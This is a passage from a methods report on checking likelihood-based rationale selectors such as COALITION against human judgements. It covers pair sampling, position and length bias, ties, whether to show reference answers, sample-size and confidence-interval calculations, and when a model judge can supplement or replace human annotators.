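| Kawabata and Sugawara | Verifier trained on the model's own pairwise choices | 300 pairs | The researchers | Two rationales | 60–63% wins over an ordinary verifier |
| Gurung and Lapata | Perplexity improvement on the real chapter | 60 pairs | Creative writers | Two chapters, not the plans | Spearman correlation 0.33 |
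| Jiang and colleagues | Likelihood of a reference response | Groups of outputs for writing prompts | Stronger models | Ranking of outputs | Kendall correlation 0.54 |

Only COALITION and COLLATE, both from the same team, had people choose between two rationales that a likelihood score had ranked. That is little evidence for a technique that many methods now use. The survey by Yang and colleagues includes VeriFree, which rewards reasoning by the probability of the reference answer. With the same scoring model and prompt, VeriFree would pick the same rationales as COALITION, so the two tests are somewhat relevant to it. The survey also describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the answer tokens whose probabilities vary most across samples of reasoning. That weighting can change which rationale scores higher, so the two tests don't cover it.

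## How should pairs be shown to judges, and who should judge?

Anyone who repeats the COALITION test on other questions or models has to decide which pairs to show, what to tell the judges and whom to ask. Each choice can change the agreement rate by several points even when the score stays the same, so researchers should make these choices before any judge sees a pair.

### Choosing pairs and hiding where they came from

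The pairs should be a random sample of those the selector actually decides. Researchers who pick examples by hand tend to choose pairs with an obvious winner, which makes the score look better than it is. A random sample from the wrong pool can also mislead. For example, COALITION's training filter seems to keep little more than a third of pairs. Suppose 36 per cent of pairs pass such a filter, and people agree with the score on 85 per cent of those and 70 per cent of the rest. A random sample of all pairs would then give an agreement rate of about 75 per cent, ten points below the rate for the pairs that reach training. Pairs whose scores tie, because of rounding or clipping, don't belong in the sample, since the selector has made no choice to check.

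Judges shouldn't know which model wrote each rationale, or they may favour the one with the better reputation. In *GDPval* (2025), a comparison of professional work by people and models, experts ranked unlabelled documents. Neutral labels can still bias judges if they stay the same, because a judge who has read three good rationales from "Model A" will expect the next one to be good too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four chatbots, with new labels for each round of conversations.

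Judges also shouldn't know which rationale the score chose, because they may defer to it. This is hard to hide when the researchers are the judges, as Kawabata and Sugawara were, but they can judge first and compute the scores afterwards. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the researcher was the only human grader, and finished marking a sample of exam papers before running the model on them. A visible score can also distort choices indirectly. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that when workers chose among several answers to a question, displaying the answers' popularity scores strengthened their tendency to choose by position.

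### What the order of the texts can do

A program should randomly choose which rationale appears on the left, or first, and record the order. Suppose a judge chooses by quality on 90 per cent of pairs and agrees with the score on 80 per cent of those. On the remaining 10 per cent, the judge picks the first text. The choices based on quality then match the score on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of all pairs, while agreement on the remaining 10 per cent depends on whether the better-scoring rationale is shown first.

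| Position of the score's choice | Matches from quality | Matches from position | Measured agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always first | 72 | 10 | 82% |
| Always second | 72 | 0 | 72% |
| Random | 72 | 5 | 77% |

The same judge and the same score can therefore produce results ten points apart, depending only on the order in which a program lists the texts. Random order removes this bias but doesn't recover the 80 per cent, because the choices based on position are still in the data and match the score only half of the time. Patnaik and colleagues shuffled their rationales, so order bias is unlikely to explain their 81 per cent, but choices based on position may have lowered it.

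If the display order is recorded, a researcher can estimate position bias by comparing how often judges prefer the selected rationale when it is shown first and when it is shown second. In the example, these rates are 82% and 72%, and the 10-point difference is the share of pairs that the judge decides by position. The method fails if judges have opposite biases, because when half favour the first text and half the second, the difference is zero even though position adds just as much noise.

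Showing a sample of pairs twice, in opposite orders and some time apart, reveals both habits. A judge who chooses by position will switch to the other rationale when the order changes. In the example, this happens in 10 per cent of the repeated pairs, and correcting for it gives (77 − 5) / 0.9 = 80 per cent. A judge who guesses at random will also switch, but on only about half of the guessed pairs, so the correction is then too small.

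Position seems to have a modest effect on human judges. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions of their four chatbots, so without a position effect each position would have come top about 25 per cent of the time. The last position came top in 28.6 per cent of trials and the other three in 23 to 24 per cent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared two responses to the same prompt, preferring the second in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. If position caused the whole gap, it decided about 6.5 per cent of the pairs where annotators had a preference, somewhat less than in the worked example.

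Position may not have caused it, though. The researchers point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators also rated each response for helpfulness, and these ratings favoured the second by a similar margin. This fits with the second responses being better, but the annotators saw both texts while rating them, so position could have affected the ratings too. The problem is clearer in *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence. The correct answer came second in most of the items its human annotators saw, so a preference for the second option could reflect either position or correctness.

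Model judges can be far more sensitive to order. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they picked the option shown first in both orders for 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and the option shown second in both orders for another 4.2 per cent. Across the 27 sets of choices by older models in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the share of items decided by position ranged from 8 to 84 per cent, with a median of 40. Showing every pair in both orders pulled the results towards 50 per cent, as random order does in the example.

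### Ties, instructions and exclusions

Judges should be able to say that neither rationale is better. Wang and colleagues left this option out of *HelpSteer2-Preference* because they thought it would let annotators avoid difficult comparisons, although annotators could reject a pair if both responses were too bad to compare. Forcing a choice did reveal some shared preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

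In a test of selection, however, forced choices mix preferences with guesses. If each COALITION annotator had been forced to guess in the roughly 28 tied pairs, about 14 guesses would have matched the score by chance. Added to the 38 actual matches, they would have lowered the agreement rate from 81 to 69 per cent (52 of 75) without any change of opinion. A good compromise is to allow ties, then ask for a best guess and record it separately. It also helps to distinguish "equally good" from "equally bad", since selecting from two bad rationales means training on a bad one.

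The instructions have to define "better", because a rationale can be more correct than another but less complete, or clearer but less useful. A judge who looks only at answers will call the two rationales about Sylvie's salary a tie, but a judge who looks at the steps will prefer one of them. Without a definition, the researcher can't tell whether two judges disagree about the rationales or about what "better" means. One workable rule is to rank correctness first, including the correctness of the steps, then completeness, then clarity. The instructions should also say who a "useful" rationale is meant to help, whether a small model or a person.

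It is also worth telling judges which errors to look for, because missing steps are easy to overlook. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning about moral scenarios and showed each of 800 people a single chain. People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5 per cent of the error-free chains. Missing steps were the hardest error for models to spot too, but a prompt that described the types of error raised their detection rate from 31 to 79 per cent with no more false alarms. The researchers didn't try this on people, but asking human judges whether each rationale skips a step would be easy and might have a similar effect.

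Judges can be given detailed instructions and still be asked for one overall choice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. Practising lawyers then judged the documents both by comparing pairs and by scoring single documents against a list of criteria. For each task, the researchers correlated the ranking from each method with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for criteria scores, and comparisons took less than half the time. The result may partly depend on these particular criteria and on how the researchers created the differences in quality, but it supports asking for an overall choice. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* recommends rating separate attributes because a preference alone doesn't show why the judge chose one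 rationale over the other. Judges can do both if they make the overall choice first and then explain it or rate the separate attributes.

Researchers should also decide in advance which judgements they will discard, because exclusions can change a result greatly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and their raw agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also removing the pairs with an average preference near zero, which made up 22 per cent of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

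These exclusions were reasonable there because the aim was clean training data. In a test of selection, they would remove the pairs that people find hard, which are probably also the pairs on which the score and the judges disagree most. Acceptable reasons for exclusion include a failed attention check or a text that didn't display properly. The researcher should write down the reasons for exclusion before comparing any judgement with the score, and report how many judgements each one removed.

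### Should judges see the reference answer?

There is a good case for showing judges the reference answer, because people are poor at telling from an explanation whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little above chance, while the models' own internal confidence reached about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, but newer models may well explain their wrong answers more convincingly.

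In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Judges who don't have the reference answer may therefore prefer the rationale that argues more persuasively for a wrong answer. If they are shown the reference answer, they at least know that one of the rationales has gone wrong and can look for the error.

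Judges may read only the last line, and their agreement with the score would then be weak evidence about the reasoning. Agreeing with a conclusion may also make readers less careful. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who missed a planted error agreed with the model's verdict more than people who noticed it (4.08 against 3.30 on a seven-point scale). But noticing the error could itself have made people agree less, so this doesn't prove that agreement made the others careless.

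Hiding answers is one way to make people read the reasoning. *LLM4Trust* (2026) included a user study in which participants read models' reasoning about whether one person would trust another, with each model's final answer hidden to encourage careful reading. This is harder with the rationales in a selection test, because the reasoning itself can reveal the answer. For example, if the second-to-last line of an arithmetic rationale is "5 × 7 = 35", judges can still see the answer after the last line is deleted.

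It is probably best to collect judgements both with and without the reference answer. Judges first answer the question themselves, then read the two rationales and choose one, and only then see the reference answer and choose again. The first choice shows which rationale convinced them, and the second shows which they prefer once they know the answer. If agreement with the score rises from, say, 74 to 84 per cent between the two choices, the extra ten points come from knowing the answer. Seeing it may have helped judges notice errors they had missed, or they may be rewarding whichever rationale ends with the right answer. Pairs that reach the same final answer help to separate these two explanations.

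Judges who are asked twice may stick to their first choice to seem consistent. Showing the reference answer to a random half of the judges avoids this but needs more people. If a researcher can run only one version, whether to show the answer should depend on the questions. Judges can work out most grade-school arithmetic themselves, so they don't need the answer. On questions they can't solve, their choices without it mostly measure how convincing the rationales are.

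### What sways people who compare explanations

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* is the most direct attempt to find out what people reward. The researchers used existing human preferences between model responses to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and 80 questions from a smaller collection called MT Bench. Three models and the researchers scored the responses on 12 attributes. The researchers then trained a program to predict the preferences from these scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to its predictions.

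Two collections and four sources of scores gave eight analyses. Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* defines plausibility as whether a rationale sounds right, "regardless of truth". When the researchers scored the Chatbot Arena responses themselves, completeness and plausibility both ranked above correctness. Good grammar was never in the top five, perhaps because nearly all the texts were fluent.

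This is a reason to worry about judges who lack the reference answer, but it doesn't prove that they prefer plausible errors. Correct rationales usually sound right too, and when two attributes overlap like this, a prediction program can divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily. The human attribute scores came from only the three lead researchers and covered only a sample of the responses.

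Length also influences which text people choose. In the chatbot comparison by Kirk and colleagues, the odds that people would choose a chatbot were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters in its first response. Between two otherwise equal texts, that would turn an even split into 61 to 39. If the effect stayed the same at larger differences, an extra 300 characters, or about 50 words, would make it 79 to 21. A score that always picked the longer text could then nearly match COALITION's agreement rate.

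That is an extreme case. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their own likelihood score and length, and the people in the chatbot study may have been rewarding content rather than length. *PRIMEAPE* notes that content and length vary together. Steyvers and colleagues came closer to separating them by having models explain the same answers at different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

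A good way to handle length bias is to record the rationales' lengths and report agreement separately for pairs in which the longer rationale scored higher and pairs in which the shorter one did. If agreement is high only in the first group, it may reflect a bias toward longer texts in both the judgements and the scores. Cutting rationales to equal length before showing them isn't a good alternative, because the judges would then read different texts from the ones the model scored.

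A confident tone can discourage people from looking for mistakes. Park and colleagues rewrote their chains of reasoning with hedges such as "might", neutral wording, or confident phrases such as "without doubt". People reported an error in 50.4 per cent of the hedged chains, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones. These figures seem to include error-free chains, since the rate for flawed chains alone was about 58 per cent. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined. Each person saw only one chain, so it is unclear how much tone matters when people see two rationales side by side and only one hedges.

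Explanations can also change what people believe about the answer. *Everything is Plausible* (Palta, Rankel et al., 2025) gives fuller results for the experiment in which rationales for wrong CSQA answers made those answers seem more plausible. Its 3,000 human ratings cover one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions, half from CSQA and half from Social IQA (SIQA), which is about everyday social situations. People saw each answer with a rationale for it, a rationale against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. The table shows how the average rating on the five-point scale differed from the average without any rationale.

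| Answer | Rationale for | Rationale against | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIQA, right | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| SIQA, wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CSQA, right | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CSQA, wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments against right answers changed ratings the most, lowering the ratings of those answers by more than a point. When people read both sides, they still rated right answers above wrong ones, but the gap shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on SIQA and from 1.9 to 1.5 on CSQA. Ordinary people count as experts on these questions. In a side-by-side test, a rationale for a wrong option can also attack the right one, so judges may face both kinds of argument at once.

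Judges may not notice that a rationale has swayed them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. A researcher who gives more weight to confident judgements could therefore favour the most persuasive rationales.

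Earlier studies of now-outdated models had already found that persuading readers is different from helping them. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions before and after reading a rationale from GPT-3 or a smaller model. They counted a rationale as useful only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. By that strict standard, 18 per cent of rationales were useful on StrategyQA and 15 per cent on OBQA, a set of science questions. After reading the rationales, people still answered 35 and 55 per cent of the questions wrong, respectively. Whether a rationale helped people was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly.

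In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024), models chose the better of two arguments on a controversial topic and explained their choice. Three crowd workers then compared the explanations in pairs for persuasiveness. They could call two explanations equally persuasive, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each verdict. Of the features the researchers examined, saying why the other argument was worse contributed most to an explanation's persuasiveness. This is consistent with the later experiment by Palta and colleagues, in which arguments against an answer had a strong effect.

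### When judges need expertise

Judges need expertise when they can't reliably solve the questions themselves. Most careful adults could judge COALITION's datasets. Steyvers and colleagues used harder questions, from school and professional subjects, which most of their participants couldn't solve. People gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time and were almost exactly as accurate (51 per cent against 52 for GPT-3.5, and 45 against 47 for PaLM 2). When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Judges in this position can't add much to the information in the rationales. Having judges answer each question before they read the rationales would reveal the problem early.

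Experts are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In *GDPval*, experts in the relevant occupation took more than an hour on average to make each comparison, and two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI systems in companies, identifies expert time as the main constraint, and calls for at least two expert graders per task and a third to settle disagreements.

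A model could judge the pairs instead of people, but model judges vary in reliability. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, close to the rate at which experts agreed with each other. But when Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant and rank the same four conversations, it picked the participant's favourite in only 40.1 per cent of trials. The participants' own ratings matched their top choice in 68.8 per cent. Before relying on a model judge, researchers should compare its judgements with people's on some of the same pairs.

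Long technical rationales are hard to judge, even for experts. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging a chain of reasoning takes more ability than judging a final answer, because the judge must verify many steps and catch subtle errors. The argument is about model judges, but it applies to people too. At 250 words a minute, reading two 5,000-word rationales once takes about 40 minutes, before any checking. Order effects may also grow as the task gets harder. In the 2019 experiment with answers to questions, people relied more on position when they saw more answers.

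If the judge in the worked example gets tired and decides 30 per cent of pairs by position instead of 10, measured agreement with random order falls from 77 to 71 per cent, even though the judge still agrees with the score on 80 per cent of the pairs they read properly. Low agreement on long rationales may therefore reflect tired judges rather than a bad score. Short sessions help, and so does asking judges to mark the first error they find in each rationale, which gives them a reason to read closely. If the researcher shows summaries instead of full rationales, the scoring model should score those summaries too. The researcher can check whether judges are still reading by repeating some pairs in the opposite order late in a session.

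## How many comparisons are needed?

If people and a likelihood score really agree on 80 per cent of decided pairs, about 30 such pairs will usually be enough to show that the score beats random choice. Measuring the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250. These totals count independent decided pairs, not questions or labels. Pairs are independent if knowing the result for one doesn't help to predict the result for another. COALITION's human test had 75 questions and 150 judgements, but each annotator decided only about 47 pairs, and both judged the same set.

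### The interval around 38 out of 47

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated studies. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate in n pairs. This method is unreliable in small samples. For 8 matches in 9 pairs it gives 68 to 109 per cent, and for 9 in 9 it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty after nine pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that even with 100 items, these intervals captured the true rate in only 92.5 per cent of simulations.

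They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for yes/no results on 15 to 100 items. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 38 out of 47, p is 0.809, the centre of the interval is 0.785 and the margin is 0.111, so the interval runs from about 67 to 90 per cent. The centre is below the observed rate because the formula pulls small samples towards 50 per cent. Another popular method, the bootstrap, recalculates the rate on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. Both papers found that its intervals are usually too narrow at this size.

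Even the lower limit is well above the 50 per cent expected from random choice. But the score would pick the rationale that people consider worse in a third of decided pairs at the lower limit, and in only a tenth at the upper limit. That difference matters for choosing training data, and 47 pairs are too few to show which limit is closer to the truth.

Results for single datasets would be much less certain still. Fifteen questions per dataset leave about nine decided pairs, and the Wilson interval for 8 out of 9 runs from 57 to 98 per cent. Chance alone would also make the datasets look different. If the true agreement rate were exactly 80 per cent on all five, there would be a 51 per cent chance that at least one dataset showed perfect agreement (9 out of 9), and a 36 per cent chance that at least one showed 5 out of 9 or fewer. A researcher could easily mistake such variation for evidence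 that the score works for physical commonsense but not for pronouns.

### Planning the sample

To estimate a rate near p with a margin of m, a researcher needs roughly n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² decided pairs. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so with p at 80 per cent, a 10-point margin requires 62 pairs and a 5-point margin requires 246. Judges will call some pairs ties, so the researcher has to show them more pairs than the formula gives. The last column of the table assumes that judges decide 62.67 per cent of pairs, as in the COALITION test.

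| Aim, if the true rate is 80% | Decided pairs | Pairs to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the rate is above 50% (90% power) | 30 | 48 |
| Estimate it to within 10 points | 62 | 99 |
| Tell it from a fixed 70% (80% power) | 153 | 245 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 246 | 393 |
| Tell it from another selector's 70%, measured on different pairs (80% power) | 294 for each selector | 470 for each selector |

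Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. If a researcher wants to adopt the score only if it beats 70 per cent, the calculation is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 153

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. By the same calculation, a study with 47 decided pairs would have only about a 30 per cent chance of telling 80 per cent from 70.

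The figure of 30 pairs in the first row comes from a rule in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026). If the rate at which people prefer one side differs from 50 per cent by δ, detecting the preference with 90 per cent power takes about 2.63/δ² decided judgements. At an 80 per cent agreement rate, δ is 0.3, which gives 30. At 60 per cent it takes 263, and at 55 per cent more than 1,000. Lee shows that many comparisons between chatbots are in this difficult range, so an inconclusive result often reflects too little data rather than equal quality. The same applies to a likelihood score that fails to beat chance on 50 pairs of long, expert-level rationales.

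Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decided judgements before planning the full study, but a pilot of this size can give only a rough estimate. In Lee's worked example, a 56 per cent preference in 50 judgements leads to a target of 731 judgements. But the Wilson interval for 28 out of 50 runs from 42 to 69 per cent. If the true preference were 69 per cent, about 73 judgements would be enough, but the interval also includes 50 per cent, or no preference. It is safer to plan around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

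The number of decided pairs also varies by chance, so a researcher who shows 99 pairs might end up with only 55 decided. The researcher can avoid this by showing pairs until judges have decided 62. This does not bias the result as long as nobody looks at the agreement rate along the way, because stopping when the rate looks good would bias it upwards.

### More judges, or more pairs from each question

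Having a second annotator judge the same pairs adds less information than collecting the same number of judgements on new pairs. If one annotator disagrees with the score because a question is ambiguous or because the score favours a fluent error, the other will often disagree for the same reason. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, gives the formula in planning its human check. With k judges per item, the variance (the square of the standard error) is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance with one judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' results. With two judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 75 per cent of its original value, compared with 50 per cent if the judges' results were uncorrelated.

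For COALITION, 94 decided judgements on about 47 pairs would then be equivalent to about 63 independent ones, or 78 if the correlation were 0.2 and 52 if it were 0.8. Patnaik and colleagues don't report this correlation directly, so treating 47 as the sample size is the cautious choice.

By this formula, a researcher with a fixed number of judgements always learns more about the agreement rate by collecting them on new pairs than by repeating pairs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied a different problem, comparisons between two AI models, and found in simulations that collecting up to 100 responses on each of fewer items could make results more reproducible for the same total number of responses. Repeated judgements may also be worthwhile if the aim is to learn whether the score matches the majority's choice, because a single judgement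 is an unreliable measure of what most people think. Measuring how often judges agree with each other also requires more than one person to judge some of the pairs.

Many pairs do not make up for having few judges. Suppose individual judges' agreement rates with the score have a standard deviation of 6 points, because some care more about clarity and others about completeness. If two judges split 246 decided pairs between them, the margin of error for people in general is about 10 points, compared with 5 if differences between judges are ignored. Even a million pairs would leave it above 8. In a related result, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, when its simulations tracked each rater's habits across items.

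Taking several pairs from one question causes a similar problem. Four candidate rationales make six pairs, but each rationale appears in three of them, and all six depend on the same reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the score may fail on all six. When each question supplies m pairs and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance is inflated by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 questions, six decided pairs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the 300 pairs are equivalent to 120 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when many items come from each question. *Why LLMs Give In* has 480 items from 10 medical questions, and a correlation of 0.05 would make them equivalent to 143 independent items.

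The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. A program draws 50 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each and calculates the agreement rate. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Resampling single pairs would treat the six pairs from one question as unrelated and make the interval too narrow.

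Another option is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every two pairs from the same question. The term is positive when the score matched the judge on both pairs or on neither. Suppose there are 40 questions with two pairs each, and the score matches the judge on both pairs for 32 questions and on neither for the other 8. The ordinary standard error for 80 pairs is 4.5 points. The clustered one is 6.3 points, the same as for 40 independent pairs, which is right because the second pair from each question added no information.

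Both remedies need many questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still unreliable in small samples, and resampling 50 questions is the kind of bootstrap Arawjo warns against. With many questions, it is simpler to use one randomly chosen pair from each.

### Comparing two selectors on the same pairs

A researcher may want to know whether people agree more with one selector than with another, for example with the product of the token probabilities or with their average. Testing both on the same pairs is much more efficient than using separate samples. Suppose judges decide 200 pairs, with these results:

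| | Average matches the judge | Average doesn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product matches the judge | 120 | 32 |
| Product doesn't match | 14 | 34 |

The product matches the judge on 152 pairs (76 per cent) and the average on 134 (67 per cent). McNemar's test leaves out the 154 pairs on which both selectors were right or both were wrong, because these can't favour either. If the selectors were equally good, the other 46 would split about evenly, but the product was right on 32 and the average on 14. The simplest form of the test divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum, (32 − 14)²/46 = 7.04, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.008. Arawjo recommends a version for small samples called mid-p, which also gives 0.008. A test that treated the two rates as coming from separate samples would give 0.046, because it wouldn't account for the selectors facing the same pairs.

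The size of the difference is still uncertain. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired yes/no results, runs from about 2 to 16 points.

With only two rationales to choose from, the 46 informative pairs are the ones on which the selectors picked different rationales. A researcher can find these pairs before hiring judges and show the judges only those. Kawabata and Sugawara did this when they compared their two verifiers. In the example, judging 46 pairs instead of 200 would produce the same test result, but the researcher would not learn how often either selector agrees with people overall.

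Comparing many selectors makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Five scoring formulas give ten pairs to compare. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction for this. With the correction, the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.005 (0.05/10) to count as significant, so 0.008 would no longer be low enough.

### Extending a human sample with a model judge

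A model can judge thousands of pairs for the price of a few human judgements. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small human sample gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of model judgements gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to measure the model's bias, then subtracts that bias from the model's result for the full set.

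For example, a model judges 2,000 pairs and agrees with the likelihood score on 88 per cent of them. People judge a random 200 of the same pairs and agree with the score on 80 per cent, while the model agrees with it on 87 per cent of those 200. The model therefore overstates agreement by 7 points, and the corrected estimate is 88 − 7 = 81 per cent. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the model's judgements. With a weight of zero the estimate is the human 80 per cent, and with a weight of one half it is 80.5 per cent.

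The gain depends on ρ, here the correlation between the human and model results. Each result is 1 if the judge agreed with the score and 0 if not. With n human-judged pairs out of N in total, the sample is worth about n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human-judged pairs. In the example, the 200 human-judged pairs become worth 244 if ρ² is 0.2, 313 if it is 0.4 and 435 if it is 0.6. Adding more model judgements soon makes little difference. If ρ² is 0.4, raising the total from 2,000 pairs to 20,000 only increases the 313 to 331. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a model judge if ρ² is below about 0.2.

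A model judge can often agree with people and still fail that standard. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 made the same choice as people in 68.34 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. That rate could be too low to help check a likelihood score. If people and the model each agree with the score on 80 per cent of pairs, independently of each other, they will pick the same rationale in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of pairs. The correlation is then zero, and the model judge adds nothing. With the same 80 per cent rates, the model would have to match people's choices in about 82 per cent of pairs to reach a ρ² of 0.2, and in 88 per cent to reach 0.4.

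The method allows the model judge to be biased, but it makes other demands:

- The pairs that people judge must be a random sample of the full set. Sending them only the pairs the model found difficult would make its bias look different from what it is overall. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier judgements don't influence which pairs come next.
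- Researchers must not adjust the model's prompt using the same human judgements that measure its bias, because the bias would then look too small.
- Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum.

Ties may fall on different pairs for people and for the model. One solution is to separately correct the share of all pairs that are decided and the share that are both decided and agree with the score, then divide the second share by the first.

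COALITION could have used its annotators' answers to the 75 questions to estimate how far to adjust GPT-4o's 88 per cent. The gain in precision would have been modest. Even with a ρ² of 0.4, the adjusted estimate from 47 decided pairs would have been only as precise as an estimate from about 78 pairs using the annotators' judgements alone.

The correction is needed even when a model judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes/no data, a biased judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 against people produced false positives about 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Adding more model judgements shrinks the calculated margin of error but not the bias, so a large uncorrected sample can give a narrow margin around a wrong estimate.

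### When a model may replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether researchers can justifiably replace human judges altogether with a model. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer the left rationale, Carla prefers the right one, and the model picks the left. The model scores higher than Carla on that pair because it agrees with both of the others and she agrees with neither. The model and Ana tie because each agrees with Ben but not Carla, and a tie counts in favour of both.

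The model beats an annotator overall if its success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's success rate minus an allowance, which is there because the model costs less. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. With an allowance of 0.2, it can pass even if it does noticeably worse than the experts it replaces.

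COALITION had two annotators, which is too few for this test to be reliable. When one is left out, the other's opinion is the only standard, so the result depends heavily on personal taste. The three annotators in the COLLATE study would have met the minimum.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on pairwise comparison using MT-Bench, where three experts compared conversations with different chatbots. None of the models beat any of the experts in the main experiment. Those models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets with a newer procedure, and they still passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35 per cent), or 95 (47 per cent) with the best prompt for each.

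Omar and colleagues' procedure doesn't require the same people to judge every item, so it suits studies that spread pairs across many judges. It repeatedly draws at least three human judgements per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement within the group falls. By default, the model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by no more than 10 per cent. About 100 items are often enough. They recommend the test only where people agree at least fairly well, because otherwise there is little agreement to preserve.

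Even if a model judge passed either test, its raw agreement rate with the likelihood score could be wrong. Both tests allow some loss of quality, and the judge might make the same mistakes as the scoring model, such as favouring fluent but wrong rationales. It could then pass as a substitute annotator and still overstate agreement by several points, so a random sample of human judgements is needed to measure the error.

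## Which agreement figure should be reported, and what is the highest it could be?

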